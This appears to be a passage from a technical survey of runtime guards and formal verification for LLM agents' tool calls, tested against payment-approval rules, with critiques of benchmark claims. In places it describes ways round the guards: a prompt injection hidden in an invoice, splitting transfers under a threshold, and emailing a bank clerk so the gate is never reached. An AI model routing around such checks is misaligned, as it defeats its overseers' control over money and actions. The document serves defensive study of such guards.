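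*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) constructs monitors for finite-state properties from an explicit model of how events get lost or changed, and proves them complete and optimal for that model. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) starts with a property A of what the sender did and a description of the noise, then looks for the weakest property B of the received events that guarantees A. An alarm based on B is never false. If A is "no manager approved in time" and approvals can be delayed without limit, nothing the monitor receives can guarantee A, so an alarm based on B would never sound. MI9's claim would need a statement of this kind, specifying the delays it tolerates.

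### What the evaluation measures

The definition of the machine for Rule 2 determines whether it accepts a given stream of events, so no experiment is needed. How often MI9 detects violations must be measured by experiment, and the result depends on the test cases.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, of which 671 contained an attack and 362 were benign. According to the workshop version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results using a separate prompt. According to the preprint, the traces came from the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the results are the same in both versions. A language model also calculated the scores by following a rule-based script.

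The comparison systems were OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, and LangSmith, a service that records the runs of LLM applications. Wang and colleagues combined each with Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates policies.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | LangSmith with Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
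| Types of violation detected | 94.41% | 84.44% | 60.46% |
| "False positive rate" | 0.0121% | 0.0242% | 0% |
| Violations with an earlier warning | 0.672 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Attempts blocked at runtime | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

It is hard to tell how much of this result is due to the state machines. Wang and colleagues state that MI9's detection is rule-based and does not depend on a language model. But the judge scored logs that Gemini had generated, and Wang and colleagues answered "no" when the workshop's checklist asked whether the paper includes computational experiments. The result may therefore mainly show that one Gemini model can recognise violations in another's account of what MI9 would do.

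The comparison also gives MI9 cognitive events, such as changes of goal, that neither of the other systems receives. Wang and colleagues attribute LangSmith's low score to not receiving them, so at least part of MI9's lead comes from the event schema. They put the lead over OpenTelemetry at 5.55 percentage points, but the figures in their table differ by 5.83.

Wang and colleagues calculate MI9's "false positive rate" by dividing false alarms by all alarms, whereas the usual rate divides them by all compliant cases. Their measure falls as the share of violations in the test rises. For example, if a guard catches 99.8% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant cases, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be false on a test with 671 violations and 362 compliant cases. If it checked 100,000 transfers of which 100 broke a rule, about 91% of its alarms would be false. MI9's figure of 0.0121%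 is therefore a poor guide to how often it would interrupt compliant work where violations are rare.

The detection rate also provides little evidence about Rule 2. The largest categories of attack are prompt injection (149 scenarios), model inversion, in which an attacker extracts training data from a model (148), and data poisoning (111). None of the ten categories is a missing or late approval, although individual scenarios may include one. Wang and colleagues do not report separate results for the conformance engine or for events that arrive late. They also write that tests in production environments must complement the synthetic ones.

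The most worrying result for a company protecting a bank account is that, even in the simulation, MI9 blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations. It detected nearly all of them and blocked a far larger share than the other two systems did.

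## Which policies can a gate enforce without exception?

A gate can block every violation of some policies while allowing every compliant action, but for other policies no gate can do both, however good its code. Most of the theory that distinguishes the two kinds of policy predates LLM agents, and it applies regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

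Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would violate the policy. Many firewalls and operating-system kernels fit this description. Three facts about such a mechanism limit the policies it can enforce:

- It judges each run by itself, so the policy must be a property of single traces.
- It has no information about the future. It cannot let a violating prefix pass in the hope that later events will repair it, because the program may stop first.
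- If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so no mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. These mechanisms also cannot enforce some safety properties, including Rule 2, as shown later.

In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a guarantee that every customer who pays will receive the service is not a safety property, because the service could always still come later. A monitor can enforce the weaker policy that a provider, after taking a payment, does nothing else until it has served the customer. This policy still allows the provider to stop working altogether. Similarly, a gate on the payments assistant can enforce "no further transfer until the bank has confirmed the last one", but not "the bank eventually confirms every transfer".

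### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analyse edit automata, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert others. The model comes from the earlier *Edit automata* (2005), which assumed that every program eventually stops. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies* drops that assumption.

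An edit automaton can enforce additional policies because it can suppress an action while reporting to the program that the action succeeded. Once the sequence as a whole complies with the policy, the automaton inserts the suppressed actions in their original order. Databases handle transactions similarly, making none of a transaction's changes visible until all of them can be.

An edit automaton can enforce the policy "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" by holding back each payment the assistant requests. When the confirmation arrives, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, it never releases the payment, so the visible trace satisfies the policy either way.

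Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal property", provided that the empty trace complies and a program can decide whether any given finite trace complies. In an infinite renewal property, an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. A compliant trace may therefore have prefixes that violate the policy, as long as a longer prefix always complies later. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some non-safety policies, such as the payment policy above.

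This works in theory, but a bank transfer breaks one of the model's assumptions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot feign an action that needs an outside system. For example, it cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Similarly, a bank cannot confirm a transfer it has not received, so an automaton that holds the transfer until the bank's confirmation arrives will wait forever. Holding the transfer works if the confirmation comes from a manager instead, but this is essentially Rule 1, because the manager approves the transfer before the money moves.

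Edit automata also have trouble when each payment needs its own confirmation. Suppose the assistant makes payments 1 and 2, receives confirmation 1, makes payment 3, receives confirmation 2, and continues like this forever. Every payment gets its confirmation, so the infinite trace complies. But after the first payment, at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so no non-empty prefix complies and the automaton can never safely release anything. Ligatti and colleagues describe this problem for a program that must close every resource it opens. If its output has to match a compliant input exactly, an edit automaton can enforce that policy for one resource but not for two or more.

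### An exact answer for gates

Ray characterises the policies a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible. The gate receives the history of actions that took effect, the proposed action and the values of a fixed list of predicates. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Blocking has no external effect in this model.

Theorem 1 assumes that the predicates are always correct. It says that a deterministic gate enforces a non-empty policy P, meaning that it is both sound and transparent, if and only if

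P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. Π is the list of predicates, and T is the set of tests the gate may apply to data, such as comparing an amount with a limit. The gate must be a register automaton, which is a finite-state machine with extra memory for data. A policy P belongs to the class RA[T; Π] if some register automaton with these tests and predicates recognises Good(P). The policy must be non-empty because no output can satisfy a policy that forbids every trace. Ligatti and colleagues also exclude the empty policy.

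One half of the proof constructs the gate from an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and, before each action, checks which state the action would lead to. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the automaton in its current state. The trace therefore never reaches a bad state, so the gate is sound. The gate is also transparent, because no action in a compliant trace leads to a bad state, and so the gate never blocks one.

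The other half shows that no other policy is enforceable. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x is forbidden even though every finite prefix of x can be extended to a compliant trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. At each step, the history and the proposed action also begin some compliant trace, and transparency requires the gate to allow every action of that trace. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it must make the same decision. It therefore allows all of x, which violates the policy and contradicts the assumption that the gate is sound.

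The policy must therefore be a safety property. The gate also gives an automaton that recognises the policy's good prefixes. The automaton runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow. This works because a sound and transparent gate leaves exactly the good prefixes unchanged.

For the policy "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", x is a payment that nobody ever confirms. To remain transparent, the gate must allow the payment, because a payment followed by a confirmation complies. If the confirmation never comes, the gate cannot reverse the payment. Ray uses this example to show that gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata do in their own model, where they can delay actions.

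Replacing the payment with another action does not help, because a substitute with a different effect alters a compliant trace, and one with the same effect is equivalent to making the payment. Ray also shows that if soundness and transparency must hold with probability one, a gate that decides partly at random still enforces only safety properties.

The theorem comes from an unreviewed July 2026 preprint, but Ray credits the classical parts to earlier work, and the argument about x is short enough to check by hand. The theorem's soundness guarantee holds for every stream of proposals, including those from an agent that responds to a block by trying another route, as long as that route also passes through the gate.

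### Rule 1 is enforceable

Every bad prefix of Rule 1 ends with a large transfer that lacks an approval, and the gate can refuse that transfer. If each approval may cover only one transfer, the gate must also record which approvals the assistant has used. The company could give each payment order a number that fixes the payee and the amount. For each number, the gate stores one of three states: unapproved, approved or paid. A manager's approval moves an order from unapproved to approved, and the transfer moves it from approved to paid. The gate allows a large transfer immediately if its order is in the approved state and blocks it otherwise.

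As with MI9, the policy covers only the events it names. If the assistant emails the bank and asks a clerk to make the transfer, a gate that counts only calls to the transfer tool will allow the email, and Theorem 1 will still hold for the policy as written.

### Events that a gate cannot refuse

Theorem 1 assumes that every event in the trace is a proposal the gate can block, so it does not show that a gate can enforce Rule 2, the 60-second deadline. Rule 2 is a safety property, and an automaton with a clock can recognise its good prefixes. But if the trace includes clock ticks, the gate in the proof would uphold the deadline by blocking the tick that breaks it, which a real gate cannot do.

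Basin and colleagues avoid this by dividing events into controllable ones, which the gate can prevent, and those that are only observable, which it must accept. Their theorem gives three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for a policy to be enforceable:

1. The empty trace complies.
2. A program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one.
3. Every violating trace has a beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end with an observable event.

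The third condition requires every violation to result from an action the gate could have stopped. Basin and colleagues illustrate it with two policies. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The gate cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but only a login can violate the policy, and the gate can stop logins, so the policy is enforceable. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. It is not enforceable because a clock tick completes the violation.

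Rule 2 fails the third condition in the same way, because a tick completes its violation too.

Approvals are also only observable, because the gate cannot stop a manager from giving one. This doesn't prevent the gate from enforcing Rule 1, because an approval never completes a violation of it.

The company can often replace an unenforceable deadline with a policy that a gate can enforce. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit in execution steps but not in seconds, because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. The company could require a manager's approval before the assistant takes three more actions. The gate would allow two and then block everything until the manager approves, though the approval may never come and the first transfer has already gone through.

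Alternatively, the company could forbid new transfers while any approval is overdue. Only a transfer can violate this policy, so a gate can prevent every violation. The policy limits the loss to what the assistant can transfer before the first deadline passes. That could still be a lot of money if the assistant makes many transfers within a minute, so the company would also want a spending cap.

### Rule 3 with a perfect predicate and with a judge

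The automaton for Rule 3, which forbids sending personal data to unapproved recipients, is even simpler than the one for Rule 1. The gate blocks a message if it contains personal data and the company has not approved the recipient. If the gate's checks for both conditions are always correct, it is sound and transparent.

But no known program always answers the second question correctly. If a judge replaces the predicate, the gate perfectly enforces a different policy: "no message that the judge flags goes to an unapproved recipient". The gate lets through any violation the judge misses, so it is not sound for Rule 3. It also blocks any compliant message to an unapproved recipient that the judge wrongly flags, so it is not transparent either. A better automaton cannot correct these errors, which is why Ray turns to statistical guarantees for policies of this kind.

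### A spending cap for every supplier

Ray's example of an enforceable policy is a daily limit on the total that an assistant transfers to each recipient. Suppose the company sets this limit at $10,000 per supplier. In principle, a plain finite-state machine can enforce the limit for a few suppliers by having one state for every combination of totals. If totals are counted in whole dollars, each has 10,001 permitted values, so 20 suppliers require 10,001²⁰ states, or about 10⁸⁰.

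If the number of suppliers has no upper limit, no finite-state machine is large enough. Suppose a machine has N states and the company has N + 1 suppliers. For each supplier, consider the history in which the assistant has paid that supplier $10,000 and paid nobody else. There are more histories than states, so two of them, say those for suppliers A and B, must end in the same state. Now the assistant requests to pay A $1. The machine should refuse if the $10,000 went to A and allow the request if it went to B. But it is in the same state in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

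Registers alone are not enough to total the payments to each supplier. A classical register automaton has a fixed number of registers. It can store a value, such as an account number, in each one and test whether later values equal it. One register is enough to enforce a policy such as "only the user who logged in may open a file". But the number of suppliers can exceed the number of registers, and equality tests cannot add up payments.

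Ray therefore adds a counter for each key, where a key is a value or combination of values that appears in the action. For the cap, the key combines the supplier k with the day w. When the assistant proposes to transfer an amount v, the gate checks whether

s(k, w) + v ≤ 10,000,

where s(k, w) is the total for that supplier on that day, starting at zero. If the condition holds, the gate allows the transfer and adds v to the total. Otherwise, it blocks the transfer and leaves the total unchanged.

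| Day | Proposed transfer | Total before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6,000 to A | $0 | Allow | $6,000 |
| Monday | $9,000 to B | $0 | Allow | $9,000 |
| Monday | $5,000 to A | $6,000 | Block | $6,000 |
| Monday | $4,000 to A | $6,000 | Allow | $10,000 |
| Tuesday | $5,000 to A | $0 | Allow | $5,000 |

The gate never resets a counter, because each new day creates a new key. A trusted clock must supply the day, since an assistant that could choose it could start a new total at any time. The gate creates an entry only when a key first appears, so its memory use grows with the number of keys, but lookup time grows only with the logarithm of that number.

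The cap has two weaknesses that the proof does not remove, because they are part of the policy. The assistant can transfer $10,000 to a supplier just before midnight and another $10,000 just after. Also, if the gate identifies suppliers by account number, a supplier with two accounts gets two caps.

### Can a program check whether a rule ever fires?

People who write policies sometimes write rules that never block anything by mistake. For example, a rule that blocks transfers "above $10,000 and below $1,000" has no effect, because no amount meets both conditions. A linter, a program that checks code for likely errors, could easily catch this mistake. It would be useful to have a linter that could determine, for every policy, whether the policy forbids any trace.

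Ray proves that no such linter can exist for a policy language with two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs. Their instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is zero, jump to another instruction depending on whether the counter was zero, or halt. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts.

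Ray turns any program of this type into a policy with two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each tick carries out one instruction of the program, and the policy's bad state is the program's halt instruction. The action "safe" moves the automaton permanently into a harmless state, so the policy always allows at least one trace. The policy forbids some trace exactly when the program halts. A linter that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any such program halts, which is impossible.

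A gate can still easily enforce each of these policies by carrying out one instruction per tick and blocking the tick that would reach the halt instruction. This doesn't require predicting whether that tick will come. A company may therefore have a gate that provably enforces a policy but no general method for finding out whether the policy forbids anything.

The impossibility result applies to a linter that must return the correct answer for every policy. A linter that is allowed to return "unknown" can still be useful, and it could return the correct answer for many policies.

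Ray also describes a restricted policy language in which a linter can always answer. Its main restrictions are:

- Counters never decrease.
- A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, only with a constant.
- An action that names a key may read and change only that key's state and counters, within the part of the policy that tracks keys.
- The separate parts of a policy may not refer to each other's state.

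These restrictions let the linter check finitely many cases instead of infinitely many. With a cap of $10,000, every total above the cap has the same consequences, so the linter can treat them all as $10,001. And because suppliers do not affect each other's totals, it has to examine only one supplier. A trace that breaks the cap for supplier A still breaks it without the transfers to other suppliers.

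The problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The running time may still grow exponentially in the worst case. Ray checked the reasoning behind the restrictions with a script that covers caps up to three and traces of up to five actions, and describes the script as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

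Designers of policy languages thus have to choose between letting users write more policies and being able to check all of them. They can easily lose the ability to check every policy by accident. If a language's counters never decrease but its rules can compare two of them, users can track a balance by recording additions in one counter and subtractions in the other. The counters are equal exactly when the balance is zero, so comparing them restores the zero test, and two such balances are enough for Ray's impossibility proof.

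Authors can rephrase some policies to fit the restricted language, which doesn't allow counters to decrease. Rule 1 gives each numbered payment order three states instead of using a counter of unused approvals, which would rise with each approval and fall with each transfer. Similarly, the daily cap uses a new key for each day instead of resetting a counter.

A language can also help with deadlines by requiring users to mark each event as controllable or only observable. If a policy is a deterministic finite-state machine, a compiler can then look for a reachable state from which an observable event leads directly to a violation. It would find one in Rule 2 and could reject the rule before anyone relied on it. Basin and colleagues show that the general problem of deciding whether a policy is enforceable is PSPACE-complete for finite-state machines, which places it among the hardest problems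 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is undecidable for pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with an unlimited stack.

Other requirements fit the restricted language less easily. For a supplier's refund to free up part of that day's cap, the supplier's total must be able to fall. Ray's PSPACE result doesn't cover such a policy, but a gate could still enforce it by adding each transfer to the total and subtracting each refund.

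## What do solvers and machine-checked proofs add?

Ray's theorem shows that a sound and transparent gate for Rule 1 exists, but it doesn't show that any particular program is such a gate. A programmer can misread the English rule, write code that does not match the formal version, or give the code the wrong facts. Two kinds of tool, SMT solvers and proof assistants, can rule out some of these mistakes. An SMT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, or shows that none exist. A proof assistant lets people write proofs that a small trusted core checks step by step. Several guards now use one or the other, but their proofs cover very different things.

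### A rule language without a theorem

AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has the weakest formal guarantee. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For Rule 1, the trigger would be a call to the transfer tool, the predicate "the amount exceeds $10,000 and no approval exists", and the action to block the call. The language has a formal semantics, so each rule has one meaning. But no theorem shows that an agent under such rules stays safe, and someone still has to write the code that evaluates the predicate.

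Two teams with rival systems have tested AgentSpec on customer-service tasks, and one of them also tested it on file and document tasks. In one set of tests, 65% to 86% of runs on ordinary tasks complied with the policy, depending on the model and the task. In the other set, the range was 47% to 93%. The teams wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so an expert might achieve higher compliance. Still, these results show that a precise rule language does not guarantee compliance with the company's policy.

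### Checking each call with a solver

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a guard for "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that extend an agent. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as that the agent must validate a file before using it, but usually nothing enforces them. VIGIL handles each proposed call in four steps:

1. It turns the tool calls so far into typed events that record which values passed from one call to the next.
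2. It fills in the general rule with the objects of this run.
3. It combines the events, the proposed call and the rule into a formula for an SMT solver.
4. If the formula has no solution, the call would break the rule, and VIGIL blocks it.

In the preprint's main example, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, then uses this estimate to detect moving objects without validating it first. Each call is valid on its own, and the final output passes its format check. The only violation is the missing validation step between the two calls. When the solver finds a contradiction, it also returns a small set of statements that cannot all be true, and VIGIL uses this set to identify the call at fault.

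The solver's task is fairly easy because a recorded trace is finite. A policy such as "Every estimate was validated before use" becomes a list of plain conditions about the recorded events. A "safe" verdict means the recorded trace satisfies the formal policy. Li and colleagues assume the recording is complete, and they state that VIGIL cannot observe anything computed inside an opaque script.

### Agent-C's argument, step by step

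Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use a solver in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, but they prove a theorem about the loop around it. Their system, Agent-C, checks a tool call while the model is generating it. Its rules can require one call before or after another, restrict arguments, and refer to the outputs of earlier calls or to data that the tools store.

Let τ be the trace so far and Ψ the company's rules. Agent-C translates both into first-order logic, written ⟦τ⟧ and ⟦Ψ⟧. The trace complies if

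⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable,

which means that there is some way to continue the run and end it such that the whole run obeys the rules. The more obvious test, whether every continuation obeys the rules, would be useless, because the agent could always break a rule later.

The theorem states that if the trace so far complies and the algorithm returns a tool call, the trace extended by that call complies too. The argument goes as follows:

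1. The algorithm can return a tool call in only two places. One returns a call that the model generated. The other returns emit_error, a dummy tool that records an error message.
2. The algorithm reaches the first place only if the solver has found the formula for the extended trace satisfiable. By definition, the extended trace then complies.
3. The dummy tool changes nothing and no rule refers to it, so adding it to a compliant trace leaves the trace compliant.

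Kamath and colleagues then extend the result to whole runs by induction, starting from the empty trace. The empty trace complies unless the rules contradict each other, in which case the solver rejects every call and the agent cannot use any real tool.

The proof rests almost entirely on step 2, which is almost true by definition. The proof also shows that no path through the algorithm skips the check. It is a paper proof about pseudocode, so it does not cover the program that Kamath and colleagues ran, the code that translates rules into logic, or Z3, the solver they use. If Z3 wrongly reported that a formula was satisfiable, a violation would get through.

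Z3 may also fail to find an answer, and Kamath and colleagues stop it after two minutes. The algorithm accepts a call only after a positive answer, so it refuses the call if Z3 times out. The gate therefore stays sound but may block a compliant call.

When the solver rejects a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. With open-weight models, whose word-by-word probabilities are available, it deletes the rejected text and generates again with a penalty on the version that failed. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. If a fixed number of attempts produces no acceptable call, Agent-C returns emit_error, and the model receives the error message before its next attempt. The agent may therefore never finish its task, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

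"Satisfiable" means only that some continuation would comply, however unlikely it is. Suppose the company has three more rules:

- After each transfer, the assistant sends a receipt.
- Before sending a receipt, the assistant must have looked up the order at the bank with the result "settled".
- The assistant may look up each order only once.

The assistant makes a transfer, which Agent-C accepts because a lookup and a receipt could follow. Agent-C also accepts the lookup, because the bank could return "settled". The bank returns "pending" instead, so the assistant can never send a permissible receipt. The trace no longer complies, even though the solver accepted every call. The proof for whole runs assumes that adding a tool's output to the trace always preserves compliance, but this example shows that it may not when rules require future actions.

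Agent-C detects the problem at the end of the run at the latest. Before it lets a run end, it checks whether the trace may end at that point, and marks the run with an error if not. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about whole runs covers only those that end without this error, so the example does not contradict it. The error mark does not bring back the money, and no gate can enforce a rule that only a future event can satisfy. Rules that look only at the past, such as Rule 1, do not have this problem.

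### Rule 1, from English to a blocked call

Suppose the company uses Agent-C to enforce Rule 1. As before, each payment order has a number that fixes the payee and the amount. The get_approval tool looks up whether a manager has approved an order.

1. **The sentence.** "A manager approves a large transfer before the assistant makes it."
2. **The formal rule.** Somebody at the company translates the sentence into Agent-C's language:

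```
before(
  transfer(order=o, amount=a), a > 10000,
  f:get_approval(order=p),
  p == o && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

3. **The formula.** Agent-C translates the rule into logic: for every time t, if the call at t is a transfer above $10,000, there is an earlier time t′ with a get_approval call for the same order that returned "approved".
4. **The trace.** The assistant reads the invoice for order 17 and calls get_approval, which returns "pending".
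5. **The proposed call.** An instruction hidden in the invoice leads the model to request a transfer of $40,000 for order 17.
6. **The solver's answer.** The formula now contains two fixed past events, and neither is an approval of order 17. No later event can change that, so the formula is unsatisfiable.
7. **The block.** Agent-C discards the call before the tool runs.

The theorem covers steps 3 to 7, if the software implements them correctly. It doesn't rule out mistakes in step 2, and the rule above contains one. Suppose a manager approves order 17 and the assistant pays it twice. Agent-C allows the second transfer because an earlier get_approval call returned "approved". The company loses $40,000 even though the theorem holds and the solver made no error.

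The company can fix this by adding a rule that no two transfers have the same order number, which Agent-C's language can express:

```
!seq(transfer(order=o), True, transfer(order=p), p == o)
```

But this rule is too strict in another way. If the first transfer fails because of a network error, the assistant cannot try again.

An agent can also get around the threshold by splitting a payment. Five transfers of $8,000 under different order numbers comply with the rule, even if they all pay for the same delivery. Agent-C could make such splitting more likely, because it rejects calls and searches for alternatives until one satisfies the formula, and a split payment does. Kamath and colleagues do not report whether this happened in their tests.

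Even a correct formula can allow a wrong call if it is checked against wrong facts. The assistant could call get_approval, receive "approved", and make the transfer an hour later, after the manager has withdrawn the approval. Agent-C can instead read the tools' data just before each call, using functions that the tools' developers supply, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. That assumption is false for the payments assistant, because managers record their approvals in a separate system.

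In their tests, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called action_confirmed, which records in the trace that the user has agreed to something. They do not describe any check that the user did agree. If the model can call this tool at any time, a rule that requires confirmation constrains the order of the calls but does not establish that the user consented.

### A decision procedure proved in Lean

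Agent-C's users have to trust the code that defines what the rules mean. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent code correct. They write both the policies and the program that evaluates them in Lean 4, which is a programming language and a proof assistant.

A LeanGuard policy has permits, which authorise a class of actions; requirements, which add conditions; and forbids, which rule actions out. Conditions can refer to the past, for example that something has happened at least once, or has held ever since a certain event. For a context c, consisting of the proposed call, the facts about the environment and the history, the decision is

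D(c) = allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no evaluation error).

The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule requires that the payee not be on a list of blocked accounts, and the list fails to load. A program that treats the missing list as empty would find no match and allow the transfer. LeanGuard treats the missing list as an error and refuses the transfer.

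Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the policy language a second time, in a Lean library for temporal logic that does not depend on their program. They prove that the program and this definition agree for every policy in the language and every history. A bug in the program, such as measuring a ten-minute limit from the wrong event, would make the proof fail. Lean checks the proof when somebody builds the policy, so the guard does not need to prove anything while the agent runs.

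The theorem therefore quantifies over far more than one set of rules, but it starts from facts that somebody else supplies. Sankar and colleagues list what they assume:

- The adapter, the code that reads the database and turns it into facts, reports the environment correctly.
- Mediation is complete.
- The formal policy expresses the written one.

Users must also trust the compiler that turns the Lean definitions into a running program.

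LeanGuard's design handles approvals more carefully than the Agent-C rule above. A confirmation applies to one action with specific arguments, and the agent can use it only once. The guard records the call before the tool runs, so if the bank's reply is lost, the approval still counts as used and the assistant can't pay twice by retrying. The proof covers the check that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not how a conversation becomes a confirmation record. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

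Lean can also help after a refusal. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that makes small changes to a blocked call and returns a changed version only with a proof that the policy allows it. They tried it on 252 recorded refusals caused by a call's arguments, and it found a permissible version for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment does not show whether the repairs would have helped. The proof also shows only that the policy allows the changed call. Somebody has to write a separate condition to determine which changes preserve the user's intention.

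VeriGuard, a 2025 system, uses a language model to write the guard's code and then verifies that code against a formal specification before the agent runs. This guarantee has the same limit, because the verifier cannot check whether the specification matches what the company wanted.

### Proving a plan before the agent acts

A guard that checks one call at a time can block the agent at a point where it can no longer finish its task. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan before the agent acts. The language model writes the plan in a small programming language. Tool calls move the plan from one state to the next, and conditions determine which branch the agent should take.

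Soteria translates the plan into a program for Dafny, an automated verifier, and checks three properties:

1. Every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition, for example that the amount is positive.
2. The plan cannot get stuck in a state where no branch applies.
3. Every path through the plan satisfies the policy.

For the third check, Soteria adds proof-only records to the program. They number the steps, list each call with its arguments and result, and note which tool outputs each value depends on. For Rule 1, Dafny would have to prove that, at the end of every path, each large transfer in the list comes after a lookup of the same order that returned "approved". If the model's plan went straight from the invoice to the transfer, the proof would fail before the assistant called any tool. Soteria would then send the model the failed rule and prompt it for a new plan, up to eight times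 in the experiments.

The record of dependencies allows rules about where a value comes from. The company could require that the account number in a transfer come from its own supplier register, which would exclude a plan that copies the number from a forged invoice. But a rule that the amount must come from the order would still allow a plan that multiplies that amount by ten, because the result depends on the order. The company would need another rule to exclude that plan.

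The proof covers every run that follows the plan, as long as the tools behave as their contracts state. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, Soteria stops the run, but the tool has already acted by then. The proof does not cover actions outside the plan, which the agent may take in the mode that He and colleagues tested. Some plans never pass all the checks, and Soteria then uses the best partly verified one. For both reasons, Soteria also has a gate that checks each call against the same rules.

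An experiment with airline tasks separates the two contributions:

| Configuration | Compliant runs, GPT-5.4-mini | Compliant runs, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
| With verification | 80% | 56% |
| With verification and reusable sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| With the gate added | 100% | 100% |

Verifying the plans barely raised compliance, and the gate removed the remaining violations. The plan also gives the agent a route to follow after a refusal, and it can include actions that must come later. In one benchmark, an agent has to read a file back after writing it. A gate cannot force the agent to do this, but Dafny can reject a plan that leaves it out. If the agent skips the step despite the plan, Soteria can only detect the omission at the end of the task.

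### What does a violation rate of zero mean?

Agent-C, Soteria and LeanGuard all report no violations with the guard in place. All three used versions of τ-bench, in which an agent handles retail or airline requests from a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. Soteria also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. The table gives results for some of the models without and with the guard.

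| System | Tasks | Model | Compliant runs | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C | Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Agent-C | Retail | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Soteria | Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria | Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
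| Soteria | Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |
| LeanGuard | Retail, airline, telecom | Five Qwen models | 98.0% → 100% | 72.7% → 70.9% |

The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Sankar and colleagues point out that theirs holds "by construction". Their guard executes only calls that the Lean policy allows, and they count a violation when a call that the policy forbids takes effect. The figure therefore confirms that the software works as intended, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the policy. The same applies to any guard tested for compliance with the rules it enforces.

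The rates without a guard are not comparable between systems either. LeanGuard's 98% is an upper bound on compliance because it leaves out violations that did not change the database and violations that depend on consent, which nobody could check afterwards.

Task success has two meanings in the table. For Agent-C and Soteria, a run succeeds only if it completes the task without breaking a rule, so an unguarded agent that gives the customer the right refund but skips a check counts as a failure. Part of these two systems' gain comes from this stricter definition. LeanGuard's figure counts every completed task. When He and colleagues also measure completion regardless of the rules, the airline result for Claude Opus 4.6 still rises, from 64.0% to 88.0%, but the Toolathlon result falls from 30.2% to 18.6%. That drop qualifies their conclusion that safety and usefulness need not conflict.

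The guards can also make tasks slower or more expensive. In tests with Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. Airline tasks run on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 each with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where Soteria needs only one plan, it was cheaper than the unguarded agent.

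LeanGuard's results against attackers depend greatly on the permissions in its policy. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, direct attacks succeeded in 57.9% of runs without the guard and 5.9% with it. But the policy gave the agents almost no right to change anything, and their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need such rights, task success hardly changed, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard admitted no call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong amount on a bill, which a guard on tool calls does not check.

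### Errors in translating the rules

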